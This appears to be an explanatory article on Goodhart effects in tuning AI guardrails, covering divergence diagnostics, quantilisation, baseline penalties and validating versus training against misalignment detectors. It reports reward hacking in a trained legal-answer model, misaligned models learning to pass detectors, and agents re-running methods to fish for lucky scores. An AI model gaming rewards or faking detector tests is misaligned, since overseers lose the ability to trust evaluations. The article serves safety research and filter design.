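| 0 (filter in use) | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| 10 | 14% | 17% | 3 points |
| 50 | 9% | 15% | 6 points |
| 200 | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| 400 | 3% | 19% | 16 points |

The gap widens throughout, even over the first 50 trials, when the filter is getting safer. A widening gap shows only that the score is improving faster than the independent measure, which can happen in any noisy search. The search is doing harm when the independent measure worsens, as it does between trials 200 and 400. If the check uses 500 attacks and the two leaders get different results on 10% of them, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 points, so a 4-point rise is unlikely to be luck.

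The team can also test the leader on fresh attacks from the same source as the tuning set to see where the gap comes from. Suppose the leader at trial 400 misses 6% of these. Then 3 points of the 16-point gap are due to luck, and 2 were there from the start. The other 11 arose because the search improved the filter more on the tuning set's kind of attack than on other kinds.

A small gap is not proof of safety, because both measures may miss the same attacks.

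### Two running diagnostics

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked divergence in a model they deliberately gave a bad objective. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of questions with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward favoured responses longer than the length limit allowed, so most responses hit the limit before reaching the answer.

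Let $M$ be the proxy score of an output and $S$ its true score, here 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The first diagnostic is the rolling correlation between the two over the last $W$ outputs:

$$\rho_t = \operatorname{corr}\big(\{M_i\},\{S_i\}\big), \qquad i = t-W, \dots, t$$

The second is the regret gap, which compares the gains since the start of training:

$$\text{regret gap}_t = \big[\bar M_t - \bar M_0\big] - a\,\big[\bar S_t - \bar S_0\big]$$

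The bars mark smoothed averages, and $a$ converts true gains into proxy units. Sahoo and Shenk estimated $a$ from the first tenth of training by dividing the covariance of the two averages by the variance of the true one, assuming the two still moved together then. The regret gap can be positive even when there is a real improvement. For example, if $a$ is 2, a proxy gain of 1.2 and a true gain of 0.1 give a regret gap of 1.0.

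At the end of training, the correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097. The regret gap had risen during training, but the correlation had been close to zero for most of the run, so the correlation gave no warning when the answers disappeared. The average true score, calculated from the published rates, fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because a missing answer counts the same as an even mix of right and wrong ones. Counting the missing answers would have given a clearer warning.

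The correlation between score and safety can also fall harmlessly when the search narrows to high-scoring configurations. For example, if score and safety follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9 across all configurations, the correlation among the top tenth by score is only about 0.65.

Both diagnostics require the true score for at least a sample of outputs. Sahoo and Shenk had an answer key, but a team tuning a guardrail may have to pay people to label outputs. With 50 labelled outputs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14.

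### Judges, audits and incidents

A second judge costs less than human labels. As with the first judge, correct ranking matters more than an accurate absolute rate, but a judge that ranks better can be less accurate on the absolute rate. In the study by Quinn and colleagues, the judge tuned on real outcomes ranked the results of shopping tasks better than a generic judge (a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.37), but its absolute scores were slightly less accurate. The study used the same 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge, which should be avoided when the aim is an independent check.

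What a pass rate means depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, points out that a 97% pass rate means different things at 60% and 99% sensitivity. If the judge raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second. A team can estimate sensitivity by adding known failures to the test, but the estimate applies only to failures of the same kind.

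People who audit the top-ranked configurations should read outputs that the judge labelled safe, since a search favours configurations whose failures the judge misses. They should also audit the old configuration for comparison. Suppose the judge flags 40% of the old configuration's outputs and 15% of the winner's, and all the flags are correct. Auditors then find harm in 5% of the old configuration's unflagged outputs and 20% of the winner's. The true rates are

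$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.43 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.32$$

The winner is still better, but by 11 points instead of 25.

Incidents in use are the most direct evidence, but they accumulate slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new configuration has halved the incident rate, a team needs about 47 incidents under the old one and about 23 in an equally long period under the new one. Incident counts also depend on traffic volume, how hard attackers tried and how many incidents people noticed.

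Each of these checks becomes another proxy once its results influence which configuration is chosen. If the team submits one configuration after another until one passes an audit, the one that passes may be the one whose failures the auditors missed. As with certification data, a check stays independent only if the team limits how often it uses the check and what information from it reaches the search.

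### Stopping early with a guarantee

The obvious response to a plot like the one above is to stop the search when the independent measure peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a stopping rule that works without measuring the true goal during training, but it requires a limit on how far the score can differ from that goal.

They describe an agent's behaviour as a vector that lists how often it takes each action in each situation. The score and the goal are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the two directions. If a training step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the score's direction, the score rises in proportion to $\cos\varphi$. In the worst case the goal changes in proportion to $\cos(\varphi+\theta)$, which is negative once the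 two angles add up to more than 90°, or equivalently once $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{rise in score}}{\text{size of the change in behaviour}} < \sin\theta \times \text{the steepest possible rise}$$

With $\theta = 30°$, training stops when the score rises at less than half the steepest possible rate. If three successive steps would achieve 90%, 60% and 30% of that rate, the agent takes only the first two. With $\theta = 10°$, the cut-off is 17%, so it takes all three.

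Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. Without it, true performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule stops the search as soon as any goal within the angle could get worse, even if most would still improve. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as without the rule.

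A filter's score can also be a weighted sum of its decisions to block or allow each test prompt, so a team could measure the change in behaviour by the decisions that differ. But $\theta$ would have to account for prompts that aren't in the test, and the test can't be used to estimate their effect.

### Quantilisation

Instead of stopping a search early, a team can avoid taking its top result. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, which picks at random from the best few per cent of a distribution that people already trust. The distribution might contain the settings that experienced engineers would choose. The method has three steps:

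1. Choose a trusted distribution $D$ over configurations and a fraction $q$.
2. Rank the configurations by score.
3. Draw one at random, according to $D$, from the top fraction $q$.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind Taylor's guarantee. A quantiliser picks any configuration $c$ with probability at most $D(c)/q$. Suppose each configuration has a hidden cost $h(c) \geq 0$ that the score omits, with an average of $k$ under the trusted distribution. The expected hidden cost is then

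$$\sum_c Q(c)\,h(c) \;\leq\; \sum_c \frac{D(c)}{q}\,h(c) \;=\; \frac{k}{q}$$

where $Q(c)$ is the probability that the quantiliser picks $c$. If the trusted settings lead to 2 serious incidents a year on average that the score doesn't count, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ leads to at most 20. With $q = 0.01$ the limit is 200. The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution is already very safe.

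The earlier example shows how to choose $q$. In that example, one configuration in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 standard deviations to its score.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of picking a faulty configuration | Average safety | The same, if faulty configurations are 3 points less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
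| 0.001 | 100% | 0.0 | −3.0 |

Shrinking the top fraction $q$ raises average safety until that fraction consists mostly of faulty configurations. A team that doesn't know how common faults are can't calculate the best $q$, but at $q = 0.1$, faulty configurations have to make up about 1% of the trusted distribution before they account for a tenth of the picks.

A short random search gives nearly the same protection. A configuration $c$ can win only if the search draws it, and the probability that $n$ draws from $D$ include $c$ is at most $nD(c)$. Choosing the best of 100 draws therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$, and in this example its average safety is 2.3, compared with 2.4 for the quantiliser. An adaptive search has no such limit, because it can make a rare configuration many thousands of times more likely than it is under $D$.

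Quantilisation depends strongly on the choice of distribution and does badly in repeated games, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work. A tuning team could run into a similar problem if it used each round's picks as the next round's trusted distribution. With $q = 0.1$, the cost limit would then grow from 10 to 100 to 1,000 times the original distribution's expected cost.

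Carey also found that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the score can underestimate a configuration. Without that limit, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee. In his experiments on three simulated tasks, quantilisers achieved better true results than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat imitation of human demonstrations on one task, at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse on the other two.

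### Penalties for moving away from a safe baseline

A team can also let the search maximise its score but subtract a penalty for moving away from behaviour known to be safe. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how large the penalty has to be. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and true goal under the baseline behaviour, and let $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_S$ be their standard deviations there. If optimisation changes the average score by $\Delta M$ and the average true value by $\Delta S$, then

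$$\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta M}{\sigma_M} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much more often the new behaviour leads to situations that were rare under the baseline. The formula assumes that the new behaviour never leads to situations that were impossible before. With $r = 0.8$, a score gain of 0.9 standard deviations and a divergence of 1, the true value must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If further search raises the score gain to 1.1 and the divergence to 4, the lower limit is −0.125, so the true value may have fallen.

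This suggests maximising $M - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda = \sigma_M\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The better the proxy, the smaller the penalty.

The inequality also applies to a plain random search, if the baseline is a random pick from the pool. For the best of $n$, the divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value is certain to beat a random pick on average only when the correlation exceeds these values:

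| Configurations tried | Winner's average score, in standard deviations | Divergence $\chi^2$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 23 | 0.89 |
| 2,500 | 3.5 | 1,249 | 0.995 |

These are worst cases over every kind of error. With milder error, a lower correlation is enough, which is why the error's tail matters so much in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. A team also has to estimate the correlation. If 30 random configurations give a correlation of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.95, so the team couldn't be sure of meeting the requirement for 48.

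Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in five simulated environments. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in three of them, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

| | Traffic control | Glucose monitoring | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on changed actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
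| $\chi^2$ penalty on changed situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

When the traffic proxy was average speed and there was no penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the glucose task, a policy can give almost the same insulin doses as the baseline at each moment and still take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range, because small differences add up. A penalty on changed actions does not detect this cumulative effect. For the same reason, a team tuning a filter should measure how many decisions change rather than how far the threshold moves.

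The results are somewhat optimistic because, for each kind of penalty, the researchers reported the strength that gave the highest true reward. A team without access to the true reward would have to set the strength from an estimate of $r$. The penalty also limits useful changes. In a pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, the best penalised policy scored −10.24, and the baseline scored −12.26.

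### Pessimistic scores from several metrics

If a team has several safety metrics, it can rank each configuration by its worst score instead of its average score. A configuration that exploits a flaw in one metric then gains nothing unless it also does well on the others. This method relies on the metrics having different flaws.

Suppose three metrics each pass 10% of unsafe configurations by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of unsafe configurations pass all three, and a search that tries 100 unsafe configurations has a 9.5% chance of finding one that passes. If half of each metric's mistakes are common to all three, 5% pass and the chance is above 99%. Adding more metrics that share these mistakes doesn't help, and it makes more safe configurations fail. If each metric also wrongly fails 10% of safe configurations, independently of the others, the three together reject 27%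 of them.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a version that needs only one metric. It maximises the lowest value that the goal could have, given that its angle to the score is at most $\theta$. For a behaviour vector with a component $x$ along the score's direction and a component $y$ at right angles to it, this means maximising

$$x - y\tan\theta$$

With $\theta = 30°$, a configuration with $x = 10$ and $y = 2$ is worth 8.8, while one with $x = 11$ and $y = 8$ is worth 6.4. The second has the higher score, but more of its behaviour is of a kind that the score doesn't measure. The method depends on the same limit on $\theta$ as the stopping rule.

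### Choosing with a detector or training against it

Some tests try to detect whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A developer can train the model to pass such a test, or use the test only to accept or reject finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a 2025 forum post, argues that the second use is much safer.

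Its example assumes that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, the chance that this model is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

On average this takes between five and six models. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. The chance therefore stays at about 10%.

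The post acknowledges that the benefit is small if aligned models are rare and the detector is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and the detector passes them only twice as often as misaligned ones, the chance that a model that passes is aligned rises from 1% to 2%. Combining detectors could help, since two independent detectors like the one in the main example would raise this chance from 10% to 90%.

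A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training against a detector can also make more models aligned. It writes the odds that a passing model is aligned as

$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before the test}$$

Training on the test tends to push the first factor towards 1, but it may raise the second. If training produced aligned models 60% of the time and made the detector useless, 60% of the models that passed would be aligned, which is better than the 50% from selection alone. The reply suggests this is most plausible early in training, before the model can fake the test and while its values are still changing. The formula is correct, but whether training on a detector has this effect is an empirical question that neither post answers.

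The reply and a comment on the original post both point out that training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 20% of the ideas work, or hard, in which case none do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model trained passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if alignment is hard, and in that case the model is certain to be misaligned. This lowers the chance that the passing model is aligned to about 35%. A long series of failures should therefore make the developer more suspicious of the eventual pass.

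A long automated search can erode the advantage of selection in another way. The calculation assumes that the detector's results don't affect which models the developer tries next, but an optimiser or AI agent that sees the results can move towards methods whose models pass, whether or not those models are aligned. The next table assumes that 10% of models are still aligned and that 90% of those still pass.

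| Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the search has had the same effect as training against the detector. This is likely to happen faster if the search receives exact scores or explanations, builds each candidate from earlier high scorers, and keeps the highest score instead of stopping at the first pass. The agents in Anthropic's sycophancy and deception experiments did all three, and a few also re-ran unchanged methods hoping for a lucky score. According to the original post, real validation does use guided search but is closer to random trial and error than to training. That seems right for a few dozen hand-picked training runs, but much less so for an agent that makes hundreds of attempts.

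### A protocol for tuning one filter

A team could combine these methods in one procedure to tune the threshold and written instructions of a filter that reads each request and blocks or allows it. The team wants the filter to miss fewer than 5% of attacks and block fewer than 5% of harmless requests. The data set sizes are illustrative.

| Step | Data it may use | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
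| 1. Fix the pool | Past configurations and incident reports | 48 random configurations close to the current one |
| 2. Search | Tuning set: 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests | The score of each configuration |
| 3. Check for divergence | Check set: 500 attacks and 500 harmless requests from another source, labelled by people | Whether to continue |
| 4. Audit | A fresh sample of traffic | One finalist, or none |
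| 5. Certify | Sealed set: 500 attacks and 500 harmless requests | Whether to deploy |
| 6. Monitor | Incidents and samples of live traffic | Whether to return to the old filter |

In step 1, the team runs the candidates on old traffic to measure closeness and excludes any that change more than, say, 5% of decisions. It may look at past incidents for ideas, but not at any of the later data sets.

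The search in step 2 may use the tuning set as often as it likes, including to rewrite instructions in response to individual mistakes. After such rewriting, the pool is no longer a random sample, so the cost limit for a short random search no longer applies. The certificate remains valid because the sealed set is still unused.

For step 3, the team runs the current filter, ten random configurations and the leader on the check set after every 12 trials. The random configurations give a rough estimate of how closely the score and the check agree, and the leader shows whether the search is still helping. The search program receives only "continue" or "stop". If the leader's results on the check set have worsened by more than chance would explain, the team goes back to an earlier leader. Doing so uses the check set for selection, so the team can't report the check-set results as an unbiased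 estimate.

The auditors in step 4 compare the five highest-scoring configurations with the current filter, without knowing which is which. They read allowed requests to look for missed attacks and blocked requests to look for false alarms. They may reject all five configurations. After the audit, their sample has also influenced which configuration is chosen.

The team tests only the finalist on the sealed set, and only once. If the team accepts a 10% chance of a false certificate, the finalist may make at most 18 errors on the 500 attacks and 18 on the 500 harmless requests. A filter with a true error rate of 3% on both attacks and harmless requests passes both tests about two times in three. If the finalist fails, the team keeps the old filter. It may study the failures and add them to the tuning set, but it needs a new sealed set before certifying another configuration.

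After deployment, new incidents are the most valuable data for the next round of tuning. The team should put a random half of them into the tuning set and keep the rest for the next check set, so that the next search doesn't train on all the evidence that could expose its mistakes.
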